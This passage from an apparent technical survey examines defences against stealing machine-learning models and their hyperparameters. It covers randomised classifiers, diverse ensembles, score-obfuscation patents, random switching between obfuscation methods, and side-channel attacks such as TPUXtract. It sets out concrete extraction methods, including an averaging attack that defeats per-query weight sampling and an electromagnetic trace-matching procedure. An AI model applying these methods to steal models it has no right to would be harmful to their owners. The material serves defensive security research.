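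Biggio and colleagues built such a defence from SpamAssassin, a filter that adds up the scores of 619 rules. They calculated 100 sets of weights for the rules, each from 1,000 randomly drawn emails, and gave every set an equal chance of being used. They assumed the spammer knew all 100 sets. They warned that too much randomness could lead the owner to pick a poor classifier and lose the benefit.

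Other researchers randomised different parts of the model. *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* (2014) varies a detector's threshold, the score at which it raises an alarm. Chen, Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Randomizing SVM Against Adversarial Attacks Under Uncertainty*, train a distribution of support vector machines instead of one.

The spammer in the 2008 example gets one move and can't learn from earlier attempts. Someone copying a model can send thousands of queries and study the answers, so the argument doesn't apply directly to extraction.

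### When equal probabilities are best

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, studied an attacker who sees unlimited answers and fits the best single classifier to them. Suppose the owner has two classifiers that disagree on a fraction Δ of inputs, and uses the first with probability p. The attacker's copy then differs from the service's answers at a rate of:

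Δ · min(p, 1 − p)

The attacker's best choice is to copy the classifier the owner uses more often. The copy's answer differs from the owner's only when the other classifier responds and disagrees. If Δ is 10% and the owner chooses between the classifiers by tossing a fair coin, this happens for 5% of queries.

That 5% overstates the protection. The attacker has an exact copy of one of the owner's classifiers, so the copy is as accurate on real data as the original. The mismatch comes entirely from the service's inconsistency, which also affects honest customers. A customer who submits the same case twice gets two different answers 5% of the time, on average.

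Vorobeychik and Li then looked for the best p. The owner wants a high mismatch and a low error rate for customers, so they maximise:

β · Δ · min(p, 1 − p) − (1 − β) · (p·ε₁ + (1 − p)·ε₂)

Here ε₁ and ε₂ are the classifiers' error rates, with the second classifier at least as accurate as the first, and β is the importance of secrecy relative to accuracy. Raising p from 0 towards one half increases the mismatch at a constant rate, β·Δ, and reduces accuracy at a constant rate, (1 − β)·(ε₁ − ε₂). Because both rates are constant, the best p is one half (a fair coin toss) if β·Δ is larger, and 0 (always using the better classifier) if it is smaller.

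With error rates of 8% and 5%, a Δ of 10% and β = 0.5, the two rates are 0.05 and 0.015, so the owner should choose between the classifiers with equal probability. Vorobeychik and Li found this surprising, because one might expect the owner to use the better classifier gradually more often as its advantage grows.

This defence does little when the classifiers are accurate. When two classifiers give different yes-or-no answers, one of them must be wrong, so their disagreement rate Δ can't exceed the sum of their error rates, ε₁ + ε₂. If both are wrong 1% of the time, they disagree on at most 2% of inputs, and choosing between them with a fair coin gives a mismatch of at most 1%. The same limit applies to evasion. In Vorobeychik and Li's model, an attacker who crafts an input to fool one of the two classifiers succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2, which is at least 99% here.

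They saw this effect in an experiment with spam filters trained on Enron emails. They split the input features into two groups, trained a classifier on each, and switched between the two classifiers at random. This made the attacker's copy less accurate, but the advantage faded as the owner used more training data, because the two classifiers became more alike.

### A new linear classifier for every query

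In 2014, Ibrahim Alabdulmohsin, Xin Gao and Xiangliang Zhang drew classifiers from a probability distribution instead of a fixed set. As Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe it, the method learns a normal distribution over the weights of a linear classifier. It chooses the mean μ and the covariance Σ, which describes how the weights vary around the mean, so that a classifier drawn from the distribution is likely to be accurate. For each query x, the service draws new weights w and returns the sign of w·x, which is +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no".

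Alabdulmohsin and colleagues compared this service with two that used a single fixed classifier, one of which added a random number between −1 and 1 to the score before taking its sign. They attacked all three with active learning, in which the attacker uses earlier answers to choose the next query. On 15 public datasets, drawing a new classifier for each query typically made the error in the attacker's estimate of the weights about ten times larger, without notably reducing the service's accuracy.

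The defence works because the amount of randomness depends on the query. Suppose each weight varies independently around its mean with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the input has length 1. The score w·x then also has a standard deviation of 0.1. A randomly drawn classifier returns the opposite label from the mean classifier about 0.1% of the time if the mean classifier's score is 0.3, and about 46% of the time if it is 0.01.

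Honest customers mostly send inputs far from the boundary, so they rarely notice the switching. Active attackers move their queries closer to the boundary each round, since inputs there are normally the most informative because their labels rule out many possible boundaries. But with random switching, the answers to these queries are the closest to random.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues confirmed this with two newer active attacks, which choose queries even more efficiently. For each query in one of them, they drew 1,000 classifiers and counted how many disagreed with the target. On average, about half did. On some inputs the share could be slightly more than half, and the attacker doesn't know which ones. Repeating a query and taking the majority answer therefore doesn't work reliably, although it defeats ordinary label flipping.

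### Recovering the mean by averaging

Chandrasekaran and colleagues then broke the defence with a much simpler attack:

1. Draw random inputs x of length 1, in all directions equally.
2. Send each one to the service once and record its label y, which is +1 or −1.
3. Multiply each input by its label and add up the results.
4. Divide the total by its own length, which gives the estimated weights.

To see why this works, suppose there are two inputs and the mean classifier has weights (1, 0), so it answers +1 whenever the first input is positive. The queries (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) are equally likely, and both usually get the label +1. Together they add (1.6, 0) to the total. The query (−0.8, 0.6) usually gets −1, so it adds (0.8, −0.6). Over many queries, the first numbers accumulate, while the second numbers tend to cancel because each query is as likely as its mirror image. The total therefore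 points more and more closely in the direction (1, 0).

Wrong labels near the boundary do little harm to this attack. For example, the query (0.05, 0.999) often gets the wrong label, but this subtracts only 0.05 from the first number. The attack gives almost no weight to the labels that the defence makes most random, while the active attacks fail because they rely on them.

With the weights scaled to length 1, reducing their error to about 0.1 took at most 10,000 queries, or $1 at Amazon's price. Reducing it to about 0.001 took roughly 10 million queries, or $1,000. With an error of 0.1, the copy disagrees with the mean classifier on about 3% of random inputs like the attacker's.

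The defence still makes an accurate copy much more expensive. In theory, the averaging attack needs 100 times as many queries for each tenfold reduction in error, so reaching an error of 0.0001 would take around a billion queries and cost $100,000. An attacker reached the same error for less than four dollars when the defence was to flip 40% of the labels at random. However, an attacker who only wants a roughly accurate copy can still get one for about a dollar.

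The proof that the attack works assumes that the weights vary equally in every direction. If they don't, the mirror images may not cancel exactly, and the average can be biased away from μ. An attacker could then estimate the spread of the weights as well as their mean. Chandrasekaran and colleagues still see this kind of randomisation, where the chance of a wrong answer depends on the query, as the most promising direction for defences.

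Drawing new weights for each query can also reveal the size of the weights, which can't be inferred from a fixed classifier's labels. Suppose the service adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each weight. For the input (1, 0), weights centred on (1, 2) give "yes" about 84% of the time, and weights centred on (2, 4) about 98% of the time. An attacker who knows the standard deviation can therefore tell the two apart and learn something about λ. The owner can avoid this leak by making the standard deviation proportional to the size of the weights.

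### Choosing a member of an ensemble

An owner who wants the models to disagree more can train them to differ from one another. *Protecting DNNs from Theft Using an Ensemble of Diverse Models* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2021) proposed a defence based on such an ensemble. How well an ensemble resists repeated queries depends on how the service chooses which model answers.

If the service chooses a model at random every time it receives a query, an attacker can collect every model's answer by repeating the same query. This takes an average of 5.5 queries with three equally likely models and about 29 with ten. If the service returns exact scores, the attacker doesn't need to average them, because each model gives the same score every time.

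As with stored noise, the service can instead calculate the choice from the input and a secret key, so that a repeated query always goes to the same member. An attacker can then send near-duplicates of the query. If each small change to the input leads to a new choice, 20 near-duplicates will probably reach all three members. Their scores will form three separate clusters as long as the differences between members' scores are larger than the shifts caused by the small changes to the input.

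Sending all similar inputs to the same member prevents this, but the attacker then sees an ordinary fixed model within each region. Attacks that look for kinks in a network's output can proceed there as usual, since their three queries lie close together and the same member answers all of them.

If each user always gets the same model, their answers are consistent, but they also have a fixed model to copy. Users working together can copy several models.

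Changing the model over time is a form of moving-target defence, a computer security approach in which the owner keeps altering the system so that an attacker's knowledge goes out of date. If an attack needs three days' worth of queries, changing the model every night stops the attacker from finishing it on any one model. But an attacker who pays for more queries, or opens three accounts, can finish in a day. A stolen copy also keeps working after the owner changes the model.

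Replacing the model is a poor way to protect λ in particular. If the owner retrains on new data with the same λ, an attacker who has that data can estimate λ again from each new model. The estimates should differ only by their errors, so the attacker can average them.

### Averaging different architectures

*MISLEADER* also uses a varied ensemble, but without random switching. It replaces the target with three smaller networks of different architectures and returns the average of their scores, so repeating a query gives the attacker no new information.

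The owner trains each network against a simulated thief. The thief first trains a copy on the network's outputs for training images that have been cropped, mirrored or recoloured. The owner then adjusts the network to match the original target on ordinary images but differ from the thief's copy on the altered ones. These two steps alternate throughout training.

In the experiments, the target was a ResNet-34 and the attackers generated their own images. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the attackers' copies on CIFAR-10. Attackers who saw the scores made 20 million queries, and those who saw only labels made 8 million.

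| Attacker sees | Copy's architecture | No defence | Best other defence | MISLEADER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | ResNet-18 | 87.4 | 46.6 | 40.7 |
| Scores | MobileNetV2 | 75.2 | 40.3 | 39.8 |
| Scores | DenseNet-121 | 73.9 | 47.2 | 31.7 |
| Labels | ResNet-18 | 84.7 | 73.9 | 71.0 |
| Labels | MobileNetV2 | 79.3 | 71.2 | 67.5 |
| Labels | DenseNet-121 | 68.9 | 61.0 | 60.4 |

MISLEADER did far more damage to attackers who trained on scores than to those who used only labels. A label-only attacker still got a copy with 71.0% accuracy, so a sensible attacker would ignore the scores. Reverse sigmoid has the same weakness. Some of MISLEADER's advantages over other defences are also small compared with the variation between runs, such as the half-point difference for MobileNetV2 when the attacker trained on scores.

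Honest customers lost no accuracy on average. The ensemble was 95.5% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.9% for the original target. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 labels, it was 78.2% accurate, compared with 76.7% for the target. However, the service needs more computing power because it has to run three networks for each query.

The case for mixing architectures comes from a separate test with one defensive network at a time. Copies were most accurate when they shared the architecture of the network they copied, so no single architecture can fully match an ensemble of three different ones. However, Oliynyk and colleagues found that a strong pretrained network could make a better copy than one with the target's own architecture, which suggests that an attacker with good images may not need a match. The *MISLEADER* experiments also leave out attackers who adapt to the defence,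 which the paper lists as future work.

### When the members have different hyperparameters

None of these experiments measured whether switching hides hyperparameters. The running example, a ridge regression whose weight is 23/(14 + λ), shows what an attacker could learn. Suppose the owner trains one model with λ = 1 and another with λ = 2, and tosses a coin to choose which one answers each query. When the attacker sends x = 1, the service returns the chosen model's weight, which is about 1.533 for the first model and 1.438 for the second.

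An attacker who doesn't know about the switching might average many answers, get a weight of 1.485, and calculate λ as 1.48. Neither model has that value, so a test with this attacker would make the defence look effective. An adaptive attacker looks at each answer separately. After ten queries, the chance of having seen only one of the two weights is 1 in 512. With both weights, the attacker applies λ = 23/w − 14 to each and recovers both settings exactly.

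Returning only labels makes this slower but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the service returns "yes" when the prediction is at least 3. The first model switches to "yes" at x = 1.957 and the second at x = 2.087. Repeated queries between these points get mixed answers. The attacker can search for both ends of this range and divide 3 by each to get the two weights.

If the owner considers λ = 1 the real setting and λ = 2 a decoy, the only remaining secret is which one is real, which is one bit of information. A list of eight equally plausible settings would hide three bits. But a decoy has to produce an accurate model, or customers will get poor predictions whenever it answers. A thief can therefore use any setting on the list and get a good model without knowing which is real, or test all eight, which still takes less computation than searching through twenty.

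Switching gives somewhat more protection to a network's architecture. The metamodel of Oh and colleagues needs answers that all come from one network. If three networks answer at random, the attacker can collect three sets of scores for each image but doesn't immediately know which sets came from the same network. If the networks were chosen with unequal probabilities, the attacker could match the sets by frequency, since the most frequent answer to every image would come from the same network. With equal probabilities, the attacker has to find another way to match them or train a metamodel on the unsorted answers of similar ensembles.

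An attacker can detect some attributes without any matching. Oh and colleagues, for example, could detect max pooling from the label of a single crafted image. If repeated queries with that image return both labels, the ensemble probably contains networks with max pooling and networks without it. If the label is always the same, the networks probably all have max pooling or all lack it, and switching has not hidden that attribute. To hide a design choice, the owner must therefore vary it among the networks.

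An owner could instead keep the original model from answering any queries, as MISLEADER does with its ResNet-34. A metamodel would receive the averaged outputs of a ResNet-18, a MobileNetV2 and a DenseNet-121, and could learn about the original only through behaviour that these networks had copied from it. A single replacement network with a different architecture could provide part of this benefit without any random choice.

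## Switching at random between obfuscation methods

An owner can also keep a single model and randomly choose how to obfuscate each answer. The service might round one answer, add noise to the next and return only a label for the one after that. Each method has a known weakness, but the owner hopes that an attacker who can't predict the next method won't be able to exploit any of these weaknesses.

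### The case for switching

Attacks on obfuscated answers tend to work against only one obfuscation method. Averaging repeated answers removes noise but does not undo rounding, and D-DAE has to identify a defence before it can undo it. If the service keeps changing its method, an attacker prepared for only one wastes many queries. The attacker must also use queries to find out which methods are in use and how to recognise them.

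Game theory gives a stronger argument for switching at random, as it did for spam filters. Suppose attack 1 makes a classifier wrong every time under defence A but leaves it 80% accurate under defence B, and attack 2 does the reverse. An owner who always uses the same defence gets 0% accuracy once the attacker learns which one it is. An owner who picks the defence by tossing a fair coin gets 40% accuracy on average against either attack, even if the attacker knows about the coin.

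Game theorists call this a mixed strategy. It works because the attacker must choose an attack before the coin lands, and neither attack works against both defences. If a third attack left only 10% accuracy under either defence, the coin toss would guarantee only 10%.

*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proves that, for any fixed classifier, some randomised classifier does better against adversarial examples in the worst case.

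The best experimental support for switching between defences also comes from adversarial examples. In *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) tested whether images crafted to fool one defence also fooled others. On CIFAR-10, only about 22% did on average. They also measured each defence's accuracy under each attack, and used the results to calculate how often to choose each defence to get the highest guaranteed accuracy. The attacker knew all the defences and their weights, but not which one would be used for a given input.

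The resulting mixture kept at least 63% accuracy against every attack the researchers tried, compared with 45% for the best single defence, though a table in the same paper gives 52% for that defence. On Tiny ImageNet, another collection of small photographs, the mixture kept 24.5% accuracy and the best single defence kept 11%. The mixture could also include groups of defences that voted on an answer, so some of the gain may come from voting rather than random choice.

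### Patented designs

Several US patents describe systems that switch methods or disguise scores, mainly to stop malware authors. These attackers can change a harmful file little by little, keeping each change that makes a detector's score look safer, until the detector accepts the file.

Buckingham and Beveridge (2021), in *Machine Learning Model Score Obfuscation Using Step Function, Position-Dependent Noise*, propose rounding the score, or adding a change that depends on the score itself:

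score + A·sin(B·score)

The owner chooses A, which sets the size of the change, and B, which sets how quickly the change varies with the true score. With A = 0.02 and B = 200, a true score of 0.8700 becomes 0.8513, and 0.8675 becomes 0.8544. A malware author whose edit lowers the true score from 0.8700 to 0.8675 therefore sees the reported score rise, and discards an edit that was working. The owner can shrink the change near the cut-off between harmful and harmless so that it never alters the verdict.

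Repeating a query doesn't help the attacker, because the same score always gets the same change. But the sine wave swings above and below zero, so the attacker can fit a curve through the scores of many different files and remove much of the change.

*Machine Learning Model Score Obfuscation Using Vector Modification Techniques* (Beveridge and Buckingham, 2021) describes a system that switches methods before the model sees the file. The system represents the file as a long list of numbers, then compresses the list with one of several techniques, which it can choose at random, in rotation or according to how busy its servers are. The model trains on every compressed version, so the verdict should stay about the same while the score varies. One technique multiplies the list by a table of random numbers, and the owner can generate as many tables as needed.

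*Machine learning model score obfuscation using multiple classifiers* (2023) applies the same idea to whole models that give the same verdict but score on different scales. According to the paper, an attacker can reverse-engineer a fixed rotation more easily than a random choice. Very different scales would also weaken the random choice. If one model scores from 0 to 1 and another from 1 to 100, a score of 87 reveals which model produced it.

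These patents show how to build such systems, but they are not evidence that the systems work, because a patent office can grant a patent without any measurement of how well a defence resists attack.

### A random mixture is one randomised method

Suppose the service uses method A with probability p and method B the rest of the time. If A returns a particular answer r with probability P_A(r) and B returns it with probability P_B(r), a customer receives r with probability

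p·P_A(r) + (1 − p)·P_B(r)

Random switching is another randomised method, like adding noise. *Model Privacy* (Wang, Yang and Ding, 2025) defines a defence broadly enough to include it, so the paper's result that no defence does much better than a constant shift against a nearest-neighbour attacker also applies to switching.

Tang and colleagues left random perturbations out of their analysis of ModelGuard because an attacker with unlimited queries can repeat each one and average the answers. This reduces any randomised defence to a fixed one that always returns the average. If the defence uses method A with probability p and method B otherwise, that average is p times A's average plus (1 − p) times B's.

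An attacker can often do better than that average. In the running example, the true weight is about 1.533 and λ is 1. Suppose the service tosses a coin each time the attacker asks for the weight. On heads, it returns the rounded weight, 1.5. On tails, it adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the true weight and returns a value such as 1.6127 or 1.4381.

An attacker who doesn't know about the switching and averages all the returned values gets about 1.517 and so estimates λ as 1.16, which is 16% too high. The defence seems to work against this attacker, but an adaptive one soon notices that 1.5 keeps coming back. After ten queries, there is a 99% chance that 1.5 has appeared at least twice, while noisy values almost never repeat exactly.

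The attacker then discards every 1.5 and averages the rest. After 20,000 queries, which cost $2 at Amazon's price, about 10,000 noisy values remain, and their average gives λ with a typical error of about 1%. If the service had always rounded, every query would have returned 1.5, and the attacker's estimate of λ would have been 33% too high. Switching lets the attacker exploit noise, the weaker method, with only twice as many queries as noise alone would have required.

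Switching gives less protection than rounding, because after only about 18 queries the noisy values give a better estimate of λ than the rounded one. It also distorts honest customers' answers about five times as much, measured by the average squared change in the weight (0.0056 with switching and 0.0011 with rounding).

More generally, let E_k(m) be the smallest typical error an attacker can achieve with m answers from method k. If the service uses method k with probability p_k and the attacker can recognise its answers, n queries provide about n·p_k of them. The attacker can then get the error down to about

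the smallest value of E_k(n·p_k) over all the methods k

With enough queries, the mixture therefore protects λ no better than its weakest method, though using five equally likely methods can make an attack on the weakest one take five times as many queries.

The argument from game theory fails because someone trying to recover λ, unlike a spammer, can collect the answers and choose how to analyse them after all the random choices have been made.

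*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) proves that an attacker can't expect more success against a randomly chosen classifier than against the worst classifier in the group. This limits the harm that a bad member can do when the attacker uses adversarial examples, but in extraction, the weakest method limits how much the others can help.

### Making the methods look alike

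An owner can make the methods harder to tell apart by also rounding the noisy weights to one decimal, so they come out as 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 and so on. The attacker can then no longer discard every 1.5, because some of them started as noisy values.

But the attacker can still correct the average. Adding noise before rounding makes the rounding errors cancel, so the noisy half still averages about 1.533. The other half is always 1.5, the most common value. If the attacker knows that the coin is fair, doubling the overall average and subtracting 1.5 gives the true weight:

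2 × 1.517 − 1.5 ≈ 1.533

With 20,000 queries, the typical error in λ is again about 1%. Disguising the methods has gained the owner almost nothing.

Switching between two kinds of rounding, without noise, also gives the attacker more information than either kind alone would. Rounding to steps of 0.1 returns 1.5, which leaves the weight between 1.45 and 1.55, as before. Rounding to steps of 0.07 returns 1.54, which leaves it between 1.505 and 1.575. An attacker who sees both answers knows that the weight is between 1.505 and 1.55, which puts λ between 0.84 and 1.28.

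Applying both methods to every answer can work better than switching between them, depending on the order. If the service rounds the weight to 1.5 and then adds noise, averaging the answers gives the attacker 1.5, so the attacker's estimate of λ is still 33% off. If the service adds fresh noise first and then rounds, averaging gives 1.533. Noise added after rounding can't weaken the rounding, but it makes the answers less accurate for customers.

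### When to switch

A service can choose a method separately for each query, or choose once for each account, time period or input. The table compares these four schedules.

| Choice of method | What the attacker sees | How the attacker gets past it | What honest customers experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| New for each query | A mixture of answers to the same question | Repeats the query, then sorts or averages the answers | Different answers to the same question |
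| Fixed for each account | One method per account | Opens more accounts and uses the one with the weakest method | Consistent answers, but other customers may get better ones |
| Fixed for a period | One method at a time | Waits for the weakest method or compares periods | Answers that change when the period ends |
| Fixed by a secret function of the input | The same answer to each repeated query | Sends many different inputs and fits the model to the answers | Consistent answers, but similar cases may get different treatment |

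The coin toss in the running example is the per-query schedule, which is the easiest for an attacker to defeat because repeating one query reveals every method. A customer who repeats a query can also get a different answer, as with switching between models.

If the method is fixed for each account, half of all accounts in the running example always see 1.5. An attacker with one of these accounts can't get a more precise value by repeating the query. But if the attacker has five accounts, the chance that they all use rounding is only 1 in 32. This schedule protects best when accounts are hard to open, for example when each customer has to sign a contract. Customers assigned to the noisy method get less accurate answers than the others for as long as they stay.

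Changing the method by period mainly slows the attacker down. Suppose the service tosses a coin every midnight to decide whether to add noise that day, and allows 1,000 free queries a day. An attacker who wants 10,000 noisy values needs ten noisy days, which takes about 20 days on average, compared with ten if the service always added noise. The attacker can detect a change of method by repeating a few queries before and after midnight. If the methods are two kinds of rounding, the attacker can also combine their ranges to narrow down the true values. Customers may find that a cut-off they chose on Monday approves different applicants on Tuesday.

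A secret function of the input gives the most protection against repeated queries because it fixes both the method and any noise for each input. As with stored noise alone, though, the attacker can still query other inputs.

Suppose the attacker queries every whole number from 1 to 100, and the service rounds about half of the answers to one decimal and adds stored noise of 0.1 to the rest. A line fitted through all 100 answers gives λ with a typical error of about 0.0012, compared with 0.0017 if every answer had stored noise. The attacker can reduce the error to about 0.0005 by keeping only the answers with a single decimal.

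Rounding is the weaker method here, although it was the stronger one when the attacker kept repeating x = 1. Its errors are smaller than the noise and vary from one input to the next, so they mostly cancel. An owner therefore can't assume that one ranking of the methods holds for every attack. Switching lets the attacker choose whichever method is weaker against the attack.

This schedule can also treat nearly identical inputs differently. An applicant with an income of $40,000 might get a rounded score, while one with $40,001 gets a noisy score. Grouping similar inputs reduces the problem, as it does when switching between models.

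### Evidence from random image transformations

Researchers have tested random combinations of weak defences much more thoroughly against adversarial examples, where the attacker wants a wrong answer to a particular input and doesn't need to learn how the owner built the model. The results can show whether combining weak defences at random makes them strong, but not how well the combination hides λ.

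Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019), in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, introduced BaRT, a defence that randomly alters an image before a network classifies it. BaRT applies up to ten of 25 transformations to each image, including adding noise and reducing the precision of the colours. NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, by the same team, reports that the team could defeat each transformation on its own every time.

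On ImageNet, an undefended network was 76% accurate on ordinary images and 0% under attack. With ten random transformations per image, it was 65% accurate on ordinary images and 36% under attack. With five, accuracy under attack was 16%. The best earlier defence in the comparison was 1.5% accurate under attack. Running all the attacks took almost a year of computing on an NVIDIA DGX machine, which the team counted as a further advantage of the defence.

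*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) found that much of BaRT's apparent protection came from testing it with a weak attack. To fool BaRT, an attacker needs to know how a small change to the image affects the output after the transformations. Raff and colleagues estimated this by training small networks to imitate the transformations, but the 2022 paper showed that these imitations were poor. For example, each output pixel depended only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so the networks couldn't imitate a crop that moved parts of the picture further.

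Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-label subset of ImageNet. The network was 88% accurate on ordinary images and 52% accurate under the original kind of attack, which used imitations of the transformations. When they calculated the transformations' effects exactly wherever possible, accuracy fell to 25%. Even assuming the transformations did nothing to the image worked better than using the imitations, and left the network 36% accurate.

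They then searched automatically for the strongest random-transformation defence they could find. It was 71% accurate against a standard attack that averages over many random transformations, but only 6% accurate against their own improved attack. The random choices had made a good attack harder to design, but offered very little protection once they had one.

BaRT also applies several transformations to each image, so its results don't isolate the effect of random choice. Rathbun and colleagues tested versions with one, five and ten transformations per image on CIFAR-10. Under the strongest attack on each, accuracy was 3.4%, 15% and 43.5%, respectively. The one-transformation version, which is the closest to switching, gave almost no protection.

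Randomness can help an attacker who keeps trying. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the Nag Factor. If a random defence classifies an altered image correctly with probability p, it does so N times in a row with probability p^N. With p = 0.99, it has a 37% chance of classifying the image correctly 100 times in a row. A defence that makes the same random choices on every attempt gives the same answer, so resubmitting the image doesn't help the attacker.

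They confirmed this with randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. When the attacker could resubmit an image, reusing the same noise made the defence more robust than drawing fresh noise each time, however many copies it used. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes a related way to remove randomness. The owner makes several random draws in advance, runs the classifier with each one and returns the majority label. The resulting fixed classifier keeps the performance of the random one.

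One of Lucas and colleagues' results does favour variation. DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and then cleans it with an image generator, was 67% accurate under attack when it always used the same noise. Alternating between two noise patterns raised this to 83%, compared with 88% for fresh noise every time, and three patterns matched fresh noise. A little variation therefore helped against this attack, though the patterns all belonged to one method.

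Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness where possible, but their argument concerns attackers with white-box access. They acknowledge that in earlier work, randomness helped against query-based black-box attacks. Most people trying to extract a model from a service have only black-box access, so we can't tell from these experiments whether switching would slow them down.

### A direct test

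A brief search of the research literature found no experiment that tested switching between obfuscation methods as a defence against hyperparameter theft. The closest is *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (2023), which describes how to steal the settings that control how a language model chooses its words. It also tests a defence that randomly replaces generated tokens (words or parts of words) with probability 0.1. The paper reports that this was effective against the attack and, in a test with 150 prompts, had little effect on text quality.

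That defence uses one randomised method, though it can also be described as a mixture of ordinary answers and random replacements. An attacker who knows the replacement rule may be able to undo it. If 10% of tokens are replaced with ones drawn evenly from 50,000, a token that the model would choose 30% of the time appears about 27% of the time, and dividing by 0.9 recovers the original rate.

A direct test of switching could repeat Wang and Gong's query-based attack on models such as ridge regression, the lasso and logistic regression. It could then use Oh and colleagues' metamodel to check whether switching hides the architecture of small image networks. The attacker would train the metamodel on networks protected by the same switching system.

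The methods should be of different types. Zhao and colleagues divide perturbation defences into those that change the input and those that change the output, so a reasonable selection would be rounding the output, adding noise to the output and adding noise to the input. The experiment would compare each method alone, all four switching schedules, and the methods applied together. It should also include a version with the random choices fixed in advance, as Lucas and colleagues recommend, to test whether the randomness makes a difference.

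The defences should be compared with each one distorting honest customers' answers by the same amount, as Wang and colleagues do. Otherwise, a defence could look better simply because it harms customers more. In the running example, the noise would have to shrink from 0.1 to about 0.033 to match the average squared change from rounding. The attacker would then need only about 1,100 noisy answers, instead of 10,000, to estimate λ to within about 1%.

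Each defence should be tested against at least three attackers. The first treats all the answers as coming from a single method. The second knows the methods and their probabilities and uses them to sort the answers by method. The third does the same with several accounts. Testing with budgets from 100 to 1 million queries would show whether switching stops an attack or only delays it. The results should report the error in λ and how often the attacker picks the right value from a short list, as well as extraction accuracy.

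Switching would pass the test if the best attack on it did worse than the best attack on the strongest single method, with the same query budget and the same loss of service quality for customers. Beating the weakest method, or the average of the methods, would not be enough, because an owner could use the strongest one all the time.

The arithmetic in the running example suggests that per-query switching will fail this test for λ at all but the smallest budgets. The result is harder to predict for a network's architecture, where the attacker has no simple equation to solve. It is also uncertain for λ when a secret function of the input chooses the method and the model has many inputs, because the attacker must then estimate many weights and can't improve the answers by repeating queries.

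## Hiding the design in shipped files and hardware

An attacker who holds the device a model runs on, or who can spy on the machine, may not need the model's answers. Rounding the answers, adding noise to them or switching between methods does nothing against this attacker. The owner has to disguise the file that stores the model, or the work the hardware does while the model runs.

### What memory and power use reveal

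A processor often keeps a network's weights and each layer's inputs and outputs in separate memory chips. Even if it encrypts this data, someone watching the connection between the processor and memory can see which addresses it reads and writes, and when. Liu, Dachman-Soled and Srivastava explain in *Mitigating Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* how an attacker can work out the architecture from these reads and writes, using a method that Hua, Zhang and Suh published in 2018. Each layer writes its results to memory and the next layer starts by reading them, so the attacker can tell that a new layer has begun when the processor first reads an address it wrote earlier. The attacker then counts how many inputs, weights and outputs each layer handled.

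Suppose a convolutional layer reads a 28 by 28 pixel image and 150 weights, then writes 3,456 numbers. If it has n filters, each f by f pixels with w by w outputs, then f²·n = 150 and w²·n = 3,456. The only whole numbers that fit are f = 5, n = 6 and w = 24.

Some layers allow more than one solution. For four simulated networks with four to eight layers, the method left between one and eight possible architectures. The attacker trains each one and keeps the most accurate.

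Power use and electromagnetic emissions also reveal the layers. *BlackJack* (Ganesan, Fishkin and colleagues, 2023) reproduced an earlier attack of this kind, CSI NN, on a small ARM processor. In a trace, which is a recording of either signal during one run of the model, each unit of a layer appears as a series of multiplications followed by its activation function, so the attacker can count the units. The activation function's duration helps identify it. In the CSI NN measurements, a sigmoid took about 32 times as long as a ReLU, and a softmax about 138 times as long. The times for sigmoid and tanh overlapped, so those two are harder to tell apart.

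Six units in a row could be one layer of six or two layers of three. To tell which, the attacker sends known inputs and checks which units' power use varies with them, since only first-layer units work on the inputs directly. The attacker can also guess a weight, predict how the power use should vary, and keep the guess that best fits the measurements. With 100 traces, Ganesan and colleagues recovered every weight of a small network. An attacker who also has the training data could then try to solve for λ.

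### TPUXtract

*TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) presents the most complete side-channel attack on hyperparameters. The attack targets Google's Edge TPU, a chip that runs neural networks on small devices. Google doesn't publish the chip's internal design.

They first removed the fan and heat sink from a development board and scanned the chip in a 10-by-10 grid with an electromagnetic probe. The strongest relevant signal was at 500 MHz, which they took to be the chip's operating frequency. They placed the probe over the square where this signal was strongest and recorded the chip's emissions while the target model processed random inputs.

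To identify the first layer, they ran about 5,500 one-layer models of their own on the same chip, one for each plausible combination of layer type, number of filters or units, filter size, step size, padding, pooling and activation function. They slid each model's trace along the target's trace and calculated the correlation at every position. The best match gave the layer's settings and its starting point.

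They then fixed the first layer and tried every option for the second, and so on to the end of the trace. This order matters because a layer's trace also depends on the size of the input it gets from earlier layers. Testing one layer at a time takes about 11,000 models, compared with about 31 million for testing every pair of layers.

Across 18 vision models made for the chip, the attack recovered the hyperparameters with an average accuracy of 99.91% and made no errors on 14 of the models. On MobileNet V2, which has 308 hyperparameters by the researchers' count, its only error was finding 963 units in a layer that had 965.

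The attack takes about three hours per layer, or about eight days for the 63 layers of MobileNet V2. It also needs physical access to a device on which the attacker can run other models. It is therefore more practical for a customer who has bought the device than for a visitor with a few minutes of access.

The accuracy figure doesn't cover all the connections between layers. In many networks, a layer combines the outputs of two earlier layers, either by adding them or by joining them end to end. Kurian and colleagues could recognise such layers but couldn't tell from the trace where the second input came from. For addition, they found the source by setting each candidate layer's weights to zero in turn and looking for a drop in activity. This requires tampering with the target model, and it didn't work for joined outputs. In the main experiments, they assumed the attacker guesses these connections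 correctly.

TPUXtract recovers nearly all of a network's layer settings, but not its weights or training settings such as λ and the batch size. The attacker doesn't need to see any of the network's outputs.

### Disguising the file

An app that runs a model offline has to include it, so an attacker can simply unpack the app. Zhou, Grundy and colleagues (2023), in *ModelObfuscator*, present a tool that disguises models in the TensorFlow Lite format, which is common on phones. It changes both the model file and the software library that runs it, using five methods:

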